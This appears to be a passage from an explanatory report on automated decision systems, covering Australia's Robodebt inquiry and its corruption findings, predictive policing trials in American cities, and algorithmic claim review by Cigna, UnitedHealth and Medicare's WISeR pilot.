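Tribunal members also disagreed about averaging. One decision, which reached officials by May 2016, required the department to seek payslips, but Human Services told its review officers to continue as before. In June another member upheld a debt calculated by averaging, reasoning that there was no evidence of the person's actual earnings. The recipient therefore bore the consequences of the missing evidence, although the department had the power to request it from the employer.

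A successful appeal did not necessarily help anyone else, because the department could cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method for everyone else. In November 2016 a department lawyer advised canceling a debt of A$2,495 instead of defending it at the tribunal's second level. The defense would have cost more than the debt, and the hearing might have raised questions about the averaging process. Two years earlier, a Social Services policy officer had warned that the government could not let these debts "reach a tribunal".

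### The 2017 Ombudsman inquiry

Complaints about Centrelink debts and data matching almost tripled in December 2016. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme. The Ombudsman's staff identified the right question when they asked Human Services which part of the law allowed averaging.

On January 15, the day before Social Services first met the Ombudsman's staff, a colleague sent Wilson the 2014 advice. In a conference call that afternoon, Human Services officials told her they were using averaging as a "last resort". According to the Royal Commission, Wilson did not mention the 2014 advice at the next day's meeting.

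Social Services then sought a new legal opinion on whether averaging was lawful as a last resort if the recipient had given no information about when they earned the money. Its request did not mention that Human Services had stopped asking employers. The lawyer recalled being told, in broad terms, that the department needed a legal justification. On January 24 she answered yes, but stressed that her advice was general and that she did not know what data the department was using.

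When the Ombudsman's office asked to see the legal advice in February, Social Services sent both opinions with an explanation. The Royal Commission found that the explanation falsely suggested that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed its plans for averaging. Social Services withheld the original request for advice, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

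Human Services also tried to influence the Ombudsman's report. One official told colleagues that they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and could paste in the department's suggested wording. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with law and policy. The department, which had paused the scheme in January to make improvements, then resumed it.

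The inquiry had weaknesses besides deception. According to Britton, the Ombudsman's staff told Social Services that they were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how the department had carried it out. They also relied on the agencies under investigation for legal advice. An independent legal opinion based on the full facts would have been harder to manipulate. The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, gave one in September 2019, advising that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. That November, the government announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averaged income.

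### Projected savings and final costs

The government canceled the averaged debts and refunded what people had paid. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the government wrongfully took A$721 million from around 400,000 people, or about A$1,800 each. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that SBS reports was worth A$1.8 billion, most of which consisted of these same refunds and canceled debts. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

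The Royal Commission's evidence led to further claims. In September 2025 the government agreed to settle them by paying another A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission estimated that a scheme meant to save more than A$1 billion had instead cost the government a net A$565 million. It examined costs including administration, outside experts, inquiries and the class action. The 2023 estimate excludes later compensation, which brings the net cost to more than A$1 billion.

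Even the original projection of A$1.2 billion was doubtful. Social Services had warned in January 2015 that this was an upper limit on possible overpayments and that the department was unlikely to collect that much. The estimate also treated every calculated debt as money owed.

The government's accounts do not measure the full harm to recipients. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. SBS links the scheme to multiple suicides.

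### The corruption findings of 2026

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The new agency at first declined to investigate. Its official watchdog then found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent reviewer, the former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle, recommended an investigation. The agency began investigating in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026.

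| Person and role | Conduct the Royal Commission referred | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services division head | Involvement in misleading Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services deputy secretary | Misleading the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
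| Catherine Halbert, Social Services group manager | Misleading the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services chief counsel | Withholding legal advice in 2017 and overstating the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Involvement in misleading Cabinet; stopping a request for legal advice and a consultant's report | No corrupt conduct |
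| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowing Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* explains that the investigators attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to departmental shortcomings. In Campbell's case, the documents they obtained from the consulting firm PwC recorded no instruction from Human Services to leave the final report unfinished.

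The findings against Withnell and Wilson were made on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

### Cost savings or concealment

Concealment clearly helped the scheme start and survive. Social Services had identified the flaw before any letters went out, and Withnell's assurance weakened its opposition. Without that assurance, the government would probably have had to ask Parliament to change the law, and opponents there could have questioned averaging openly. The misleading account given to the Ombudsman helped the scheme survive a second serious challenge.

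In early 2014, officials proposed dropping the employer checks to save staff time, months before anyone at Social Services advised that averaging was unlawful. Several of them seem to have believed averaging was legal. When Ryman asked two colleagues in January 2015 whether the department had "any exposure", one replied that she didn't think so. Withnell's remark about the higher cost of existing arrangements shows that officials knew of a lawful alternative, which would have cost more and processed fewer cases.

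Even if Parliament had authorized averaging, the debts would have been inaccurate. The woman in the example would still have received a bill based on income she did not earn. Cost savings therefore explain the false debts better than concealment does, though concealment helps explain why they continued for so long.

### Reforms since the Royal Commission

The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations, because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on preparing budget measures and responding to the Ombudsman. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that fixing the system will take much more.

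The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would tell people when they used automation, explain it in plain language, provide a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing the rules could have exposed Robodebt early, because simple arithmetic reveals the flaw in income averaging. The government accepted the recommendation in November 2023 and began consulting on a framework a year later.

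A narrower reform, an amendment to the Privacy Act, became law in December 2024. From December 10, 2026, it requires agencies and many businesses to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. It does not require anyone to test whether those decisions are correct.

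## Predictive policing in American cities

From about 2011, American police departments began using software to predict where crimes would happen or who would be involved, and officers patrolled streets and sought people out based on its predictions. Michigan and Australia sent people bills that they could dispute, but nobody is notified when a police forecast is wrong. Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, some predictive policing systems went through randomized trials.

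### Forecasts of places

PredPol, the best-known place-based system, grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles. A police department sends it the type, time and location of each reported crime. The software divides the city into boxes about 500 feet on a side, ranks them by risk and marks the highest-ranked ones on a map for each shift. Officers visit the marked boxes between calls.

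PredPol's founders adapted the method from models of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in a box at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past year's reports. Each earlier crime in the box, at time *t*ᵢ, adds risk that starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. As an invented example, suppose a box averages 0.02 car break-ins a day, or about seven a year, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A break-in today raises the rate from 0.02 to 0.03, and half the increase is gone after a week.

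Before PredPol, crime analysts chose where to patrol. In Los Angeles they looked mainly for small clusters in the past week's reports. In the English county of Kent, which also tried the software, the analyst relied more on where known offenders lived and worked.

### Lists of people

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored individuals to predict who would be involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. According to Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, the first version used only two facts about a person: how many people arrested with them had later died by homicide, and how many people arrested with those associates had later died by homicide. In March 2013 the police chose 426 high-scoring people and sent their names to district commanders.

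The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the list had grown to include scores for 399,412 people by July 2018. Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offense, received a score, but shooting victims who had never been arrested did not.

Los Angeles had a simpler system called LASER, in which police scored people by hand. Under the original rules, a person received five points each for gang membership, parole or probation status, a past handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years. Each police area was to keep a list of the 12 highest scorers. LASER also marked zones with many gun crimes for extra patrols.

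Officers had previously relied on their own knowledge to decide whom to watch, and many in Los Angeles continued to. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reports that five of the eight areas visited took names from informal referrals by officers, and two did not use the points at all. Of the 637 people in the LASER database, 112 had a score of zero. Any flaw in the formula was only part of the problem, because some names came from the officer judgment it was supposed to replace.

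### Tight budgets and free software

Police departments were short of money when they adopted these systems. In 2011 the U.S. Justice Department estimated that nearly 12,000 officers and sheriff's deputies would be laid off by the end of the year. Charlie Beck, who was about to become the Los Angeles police chief, had co-written a 2009 magazine article about what police could learn from Walmart and Amazon about fighting crime in a recession. Mohler and colleagues refer to "shrinking police budgets" and present forecasting as a way to prevent more crime with the same patrol hours.

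That promise differs from Indiana's, which was to do the same work for less money. The software did replace some labor by automatically choosing boxes, a task that took each Los Angeles analyst in the trial an hour and a half to two hours a day. But that time is a small part of the cost of policing a district.

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the research institute RAND, measured the savings from crime forecasts in Shreveport, Louisiana. Districts that used the forecasts spent $13,000 to $20,000 less on operations against property crime over seven months than districts that did not, a difference of 6% to 10%. Even this difference is a saving only if both groups would otherwise have spent the same amount.

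The departments often relied on outside funding. Chicago received $3.8 million in federal grants for its models. In Los Angeles, two federal grants totaling just under $900,000 covered most of LASER's direct costs, although the department also paid about $1.8 million a year for a Palantir data platform that LASER shared with many other programs. By 2019, PredPol was supplying its software to Los Angeles for free. Other customers paid, including Kent Police, whose contract cost about £100,000 a year.

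Tight budgets made police departments want more from each patrol hour, and federal grants lowered the cost of trying something new. A department that pays little for a system has less reason to ask for proof that it works. But the same federal programs also paid for some of the best tests, including RAND's studies in Shreveport and Chicago.

LASER's evaluation was less independent. Justice & Security Strategies, the consulting firm that conducted it, also helped design the program and received about $413,000 from it. The firm reported that homicides in the first area to use LASER fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but a drop in one area could have had many causes. The Los Angeles Inspector General knew of no later study, though by 2018 the department had extended the program to 16 of its 21 areas.

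### Randomized trials of the forecasts

The trial by Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's method with the analysts it was meant to replace. In the first part, the software and an analyst each chose 20 boxes for a 12-hour shift, and the researchers measured the share of later crimes that fell inside them. They used only predictions that officers had not received, so that patrols would not affect the result.

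| Police division | Crimes in the software's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Expected from random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software did better in all three places. The human baseline in Los Angeles was low. In Southwest, a map that simply counted the past week's crimes would have caught 2.9%, slightly more than the analyst did, though the gap could be chance. The study did not report how a plain map of the past year's crimes, which costs almost nothing to make, would have performed in these divisions. The software's choices were fairly stable, with 62% of its Southwest boxes still on the map 30 days later, so a good part of its advantage may have come from looking back a year instead of a week.

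The second part tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. Over 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. On days with the software's map, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%.

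That 7.4% compares the software's patrols with no patrols in the boxes at all, so it does not show how much better the software was than an analyst. On the analysts' days, the estimate was 0.47 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes, which was not statistically significant. But the difference between that and the software's estimate is 0.51, less than its standard error of about 0.67 (treating the two estimates as independent). The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did, although it is good evidence that the software predicted crime better.

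The study projected savings of $17.3 million a year if Los Angeles used the software citywide, and $8.2 million if it used analysts' maps instead. Both figures are relative to no patrols and include avoided losses to victims, which are not part of the police budget.

Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, and five, including the founders, held stock in it, which the paper discloses. The other two were police officers, one in Los Angeles and one in Kent. Random assignment limited how far these ties could bias the results, and so did the fact that officers did not know about the two maps. *Micro Places*, part of a database of policing studies run by CEBCP, a university research center, rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and the practice "Effective". The "Effective" rating seems generous for the comparison with analysts.

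In the Shreveport experiment, which had no such tie to a vendor, the police department built its own model to estimate each block's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month. Three districts sent officers on overtime to the blocks with the highest forecasts, while three others sent them to recent clusters of crime. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts.

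Several factors may explain why the experiment detected no effect. Commanders never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and the hours spent on the program fell by more than 60% over the trial. With only six districts, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the districts fell by 35% compared with their controls. Unlike in the other districts, however, officers there talked to residents and asked for information, so the forecasts may not have caused the drop.

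Later researchers had the same difficulty. Ratcliffe and colleagues (2020) found reductions in property crime in Philadelphia when marked cars patrolled the predicted areas. The forecasts were attractive because they were precise, but the small areas made it hard to achieve statistical significance. If the areas would normally have 40 crimes during a trial, a patrol that prevents a tenth of them lowers the total by four, while chance alone typically moves it by about six. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe examined alternative designs and found that only one, which used larger areas with more crime, had acceptable statistical power.

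### What officers did with the forecasts

A successful trial is weak evidence that a system works if officers use it differently afterward. In the Los Angeles trial, the average stop in a box lasted about 20 minutes. The Inspector General examined 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019 and found that 74% lasted less than a minute. Many officers were probably just driving through, and two of the most visited boxes contained police stations.

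The review could not establish whether either Los Angeles program reduced crime. Police time recorded in PredPol boxes rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018, while vehicle-related crime fell by 3%, but the records were unreliable. One tracking system recorded 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area, and another recorded 901. In LASER zones, violent crime fell by 5%, compared with 4% elsewhere in the same areas. About half the police time recorded in those zones came from empty parked cars, some of them at police stations that staff had included by mistake.

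Chicago's commanders received a list of names with little advice on how to use it. In RAND's evaluation, Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations by commanders at management meetings, and the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of them. They also compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the next year, but they were 50% more likely to have at least one recorded street contact with police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest result is based on only nine people on the list and five in the matched group.

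The police offered one explanation, saying they consulted the list for suspects after a shooting. This may have helped them solve crimes, but the first version of the list estimated a person's risk of becoming a victim, so officers were using predictions about victims to find suspects.

The list also included only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after its release, though it was meant to protect potential victims. The developers reported much better results for a later version, in which 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 through 5, even though a federal grant extension had provided money to test version 5. When RAND published its study of the first version, the police department announced that it was already using version 5.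 The department then left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019.

### Errors that produce no complaint

A wrong benefit decision eventually reaches someone who knows the facts, but a wrong crime forecast may look like a success. If officers visit an area where the system predicted crime and none occurs, either the forecast was mistaken or the visit deterred someone, and the records cannot show which.

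The only way around this is to look at boxes that officers did not visit. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that reporters needed records of where patrols had gone, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough of them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions for unvisited boxes there in 2018 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent.

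In the Southwest trial, the software's roughly 4,680 boxes contained 46 crimes, so at best about one box in a hundred was right. The analyst's rate was less than half of that. Crimes in a single block during a single shift are rare, so a forecast can be wrong 99% of the time and still be better than the alternative. Plainfield's figure was lower still, and it counted only one type of crime per prediction. Without a human baseline, it does not show whether an analyst would have done better, though it does show that being in a marked box is almost no evidence that a person is committing a crime.

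The people most likely to contest a forecast rarely learn that there was one. In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analyzed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 agencies, having found the data on an unsecured server. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told them that its members do not learn when software leads to charges. A prosecutors' association asked some of its members and found none who knew of a case in which the software had played a role. In Elgin, Illinois, police arrested a man for trespassing and weapons possession at a housing complex during a period when the software had predicted crime there. His girlfriend, who lived there with their children, said the arrest led to an eviction notice. The deputy chief said that the prediction had not prompted the arrest, a claim that outsiders have no way to check.

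The Los Angeles Inspector General searched for misconduct complaints from the 637 people in the LASER database and found only one that it could trace to the person's listing. Four of the eight areas visited did not send letters telling people they had been selected, and the program had no appeal procedure. Under the cost rule, the department bore almost none of the loss from a wrong listing.

Errors in Chicago's scores could have serious consequences even for people with no conviction. The scores counted an arrest as though the person had committed the crime, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges. Police visited some high scorers to warn them and offer help, and those they visited could face harsher charges if arrested again. The Daily Herald reports that police used the scores to choose people for targeted raids, and that the list included people never charged with a violent crime.

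### How patrols can feed the forecast

Police records show what victims report and what officers find. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, so sending them to an area because of a forecast can produce records that seem to confirm the forecast.

Suppose two neighborhoods, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Victims report 30 offenses a month in each. Every patrol also finds two offenses that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession. Out of habit, the police send six of their ten monthly patrols to North and four to South. North therefore has 42 recorded offenses (30 + 12) and South has 38 (30 + 8). The next month's patrol assignments depend on how the software uses those records.

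| Rule for sending the ten patrols | North, next month's records | South, next month's records |
|---|---|---|
| All go to the neighborhood with more records | 50 | 30 |
| Patrols follow each neighborhood's share of records | 40.5 | 39.5 |

The first rule widens a gap of four to 20, and South never gets another patrol that might correct it. The second rule shrinks the gap because victims' reports bring the two neighborhoods' records closer together. If the records contained only offenses found by officers, the second rule would preserve the original six-to-four split indefinitely. PredPol's method is closer to the first rule, since it marks only the highest-ranked boxes.

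The company replied that it relied on victims' reports. Brian MacDonald, its chief executive, told The Markup that people who suffer a burglary or car theft are likely to call the police, and that the company advised against predicting drug crimes because they depend on officers' discretion. This is a good but partial answer. In the example, software that used only victims' reports would count 30 offenses in each neighborhood wherever the patrols went. Los Angeles used PredPol only for vehicle theft and for burglary or theft from vehicles, so it was much less exposed to the loop than a city predicting drug arrests. Patrols that deter car thieves would reduce the reports from a box and eventually lower its rank.

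But some departments ignored the advice. The Markup found four that predicted drug crimes, and reported that the data feeds included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public. Victims' reports are also biased. Victims report less than a third of property crimes, and white victims of violence are less likely to call the police than Black or Latino victims. If two neighborhoods have equal crime, but half the victims report it in one and a quarter in the other, the first will have twice as many records. The software will repeat this difference in its predictions, even though patrols did not cause it.

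PredPol's founders acknowledged in a 2018 paper that place-based forecasts could create a feedback loop. They found that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones. A modified version spread the predictions more evenly but was less accurate, and the company did not adopt it. MacDonald argued that the modified version would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. In The Markup's data from 11 cities, places with many predictions already tended to have high arrest rates, which could reflect either a feedback loop or a real concentration of crime. An earlier study of the Los Angeles trial, which the Inspector General summarizes, found no significant difference in the proportion of minority arrests when officers used the software.

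LASER's points system had a more direct feedback loop. Police contacts raised a person's score, and the department told officers to seek out people with high scores. Department staff said that only contacts involving a gun were meant to count, but none of the written instructions defined "contact". Several people had between 20 and 45 points from contacts alone, the equivalent of four to nine violent-crime arrests under the revised rules. The department later proposed removing contacts from the score.

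### How the programs ended

Los Angeles stopped entering names in the LASER database in August 2018, after a public meeting at which civil liberties groups criticized its data-driven policing. It ended the program in April 2019, a month after the Inspector General's review.

Chicago shut down its models on November 1, 2019, a month after the federal grant expired. The department had made no plan to pay for them itself and had never obtained the algorithm from the university researchers. Beck, who had co-written the 2009 article on policing in a recession, was then about to become Chicago's interim superintendent, and the city addressed its critical advisory to him.

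Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020. Police chief Michel Moore said that the pandemic had strained the budget and that the department had better uses for the hundreds of thousands of dollars the software would cost. A year earlier, the Inspector General had recorded that the company was supplying it free. If that was still true, the department was only avoiding a future bill. Campaigners had also pressed for years to end the program, so cost may have been the easier reason to give.

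Money helped to end these programs as well as to start them. Chicago kept its list while the federal government was paying for it and gave it up when the city would have had to pay. This suggests that the police did not value the list highly, but a proper test of version 2 would have been a much faster and more informative way to judge the system.

### Police forecasting in 2025 and 2026

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired its engineers and took over some of its business. SoundThinking also sells ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product descended from HunchLab, a former PredPol competitor. HunchLab's creator tried to limit the feedback problem by evening out the number of predictions each neighborhood received. A few cities, beginning with Santa Cruz, California, in 2020, have banned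 or restricted predictive policing, but no federal law requires a department to test a forecasting system before using it.

Kent Police gave up PredPol in 2018, but crime forecasting remains common in Britain. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces had used some form of it. Most of those forces had forecast where crime would occur, and 11 had used systems that assessed individuals. Two months later, the Ministry of Justice confirmed that it was studying whether official data could help predict which convicted people might go on to kill. It said the work was for research only.

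In August 2025 the British government announced a crime map for England and Wales that would predict where offenses such as knife attacks were likely to happen. It committed an initial £4 million, asked for prototypes by April 2026 and set 2030 as the date for a working system.

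## Automated review of health insurance claims

A health insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment must notify the patient, who can appeal, and in many states a doctor must review the refusal first. On paper, patients have protections that people singled out by a police forecast lacked. But insurers have automated much of the work that leads up to the doctor's decision, and the main dispute is over how much the doctors still review.

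### The physician reviewer's job

Health plans generally pay only for medically necessary treatment, which roughly means treatment that medical standards and the plan's coverage policy support for the particular patient. An insurer can review medical necessity before a treatment (prior authorization), during it, or after the bill arrives. Staff or software can approve simple cases. Many states require one of the insurer's own doctors, usually called a medical director, to review a case before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's 2023 investigation of the insurer Cigna for the news organization ProPublica, regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records, read the coverage policy and apply medical expertise.

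Having a doctor read the patient's file guards against wrongful refusals. Suppose a policy covers a spinal injection only after physical therapy has failed. The claim form has no space for past therapy, but the patient's notes describe three months of it. A doctor who reads the notes will approve the injection, but a program that compares codes on the form will not. If nobody opens the file, the insurer saves the cost of the doctor's time and the patient bears most of the loss.

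### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna uses a system called PxDx on bills for treatment that patients have already received. The software compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis, and sends mismatches to a medical director in batches. Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor: "We literally click and submit." Internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum indicate that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied about 60,000 in a single month, which would leave less than ten seconds per claim even if she had spent 160 working hours on nothing else.

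A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds signing each refusal needs 100 hours to sign 300,000 of them. Reading the files for five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), signing the refusals cost $15,000, while reading the files would have cost $3.75 million.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna responded that it uses the technology to verify coding. The company has also said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. That is true, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

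The published records do not include an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is accurate. Accuracy would be a better defense, because reading every file would waste money if a mismatch nearly always means that the policy does not cover the test. It is also unclear whether the insurer reviewed these claims carefully before it used PxDx. Reviewing a small bill by hand can cost more than the bill, which gives an insurer good reason to pay it. The insurer may have previously paid some patients' claims without any review.

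### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, often in a nursing home. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of earlier patients, then gives an expected length of stay. The tool's developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. The government pays these plans a set amount per member, so a plan saves money on every nursing home day that it does not cover.

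An accurate average can still be wrong for many patients. Suppose a group of similar patients needs 17 days of care on average, but some need 10 and others 30. If the insurer stops paying after 17 days for all of them, a patient who needs 30 must go home early or pay for the last 13 days herself. A doctor who read her progress notes could see that she was not ready to leave.

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it let the tool override doctors and ended coverage too early, leaving families to pay for the care themselves. The health news site STAT reported that year that naviHealth managers had told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that doctors make the coverage decisions under Medicare's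 rules.

Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law barred several state-law claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Chipman and Graham explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The surviving claims therefore depend more on who made the decisions than on how accurate the predictions were.

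In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to turn over a broad set of documents. They include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could still invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for new defenses had passed more than a year earlier. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

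### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The lawsuit's best-known allegation is that more than 90% of the nH Predict denials that patients appealed were reversed. This figure cannot support the common reading that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, because the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 10 of them and win 9, a reversal rate of 90%. If appeals always reach the right answer, 9 denials were wrong and 1 was right, but nobody has examined the other 990. If all of those were right, the insurer erred in 9 cases out of 1,000, or 0.9%. If all of them were wrong, it erred in 999, or 99.9%. In general, with *N* denials, *A* appeals and *R* reversals, the error rate lies between

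*R* / *N* and (*R* + *N* − *A*) / *N*

The range narrows only as more people appeal. PBS cites federal data for 2021 in which insurers issued more than 49 million denials and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, even if patients won every appeal, the results would provide almost no evidence about the other denials.

Figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans are more useful. A congressional committee chair wrote that members appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reports. The error rate was then somewhere between 16% and 96%. The range is still wide, but a minimum of 16% is bad enough to justify an investigation. (These denials did not come from PxDx, which handles bills after treatment.)

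People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose claim is denied. A patient with thorough records and a doctor willing to write letters is more likely to appeal and more likely to win, so appealed denials may be wrong more often than average. But illness and confusion keep some people with strong cases from appealing, and in Michigan tens of thousands of false fraud findings went unappealed. A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, since the patient may have sent new documents.

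A random sample avoids most of these problems. In 2022 the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services published a review of 250 prior authorization denials, drawn from one week's decisions at 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier reported that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of Medicare Advantage denials, and that the plans reversed 75% of those. The two studies cover different years, but the gap between 13% and 75% suggests that the reversal rate on appeal can greatly overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. The 13% figure is also a rough baseline for reviews of this kind, though no one has published one for nH Predict.

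### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, had rarely required them to get approval before treating a patient. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began requiring a review for certain treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run through 2031. One private company in each state uses AI and its own clinicians to review treatments such as spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. A doctor can still treat a patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

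WISeR therefore adds a check on doctors. CMS argues in its request for applications that unnecessary procedures can injure patients as well as waste money, and it left out services where a delay could be dangerous. The agency also had some evidence that the technology worked. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), private plans told the agency that software had made some approvals almost instantaneous. The request for applications cites a pilot in which a model's recommendations on one kind of spinal surgery closely matched those of a group of doctors. Neither the plans' reports nor the pilot measured how often a vendor would wrongly refuse the treatments in WISeR.

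### How CMS pays the vendors

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. A WISeR vendor earns money only when it refuses. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each qualifying refusal of a prior authorization request at

*B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *q*

Here *B* is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient has the treatment. The discount *d* is the share of claims for that treatment that the regular contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that Medicare does not pay vendors for savings it was already making. The quality multiplier *q* is 100% for a vendor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for 60% to 84%, and 90% for any lower score.

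Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and *d* is 3%. A vendor earns $242.50 for refusing it if its quality score is good, $218.25 if its score is the worst possible, and nothing for approving it. Because the penalty is at most 10%, a vendor whose score fell from the top band to the bottom would still earn more if it increased its paid refusals by more than about 11%. CMS can also withhold payment or terminate a vendor for poor performance, and those threats may matter more than the multiplier.

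CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the design. A vendor loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. The vendor gets only one payment for a given patient and treatment within 120 days, however many requests the doctor submits, and it pays for every review. A vendor that wrongly refuses a request can therefore end up paying for a second review and earning nothing.

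Whether wrongful refusals are profitable for the vendor depends on how often doctors contest them. Suppose a second review costs the vendor $40 and always corrects the mistake. Compared with approving the $1,000 treatment, a wrongful refusal gains the vendor $242.50 if the doctor gives up and loses it $40 if the doctor resubmits. Wrongful refusals are therefore profitable on average unless doctors contest more than about 86% of them. Unlimited resubmissions make contesting a refusal easier than a formal appeal would, but each one takes staff time in the doctor's office.

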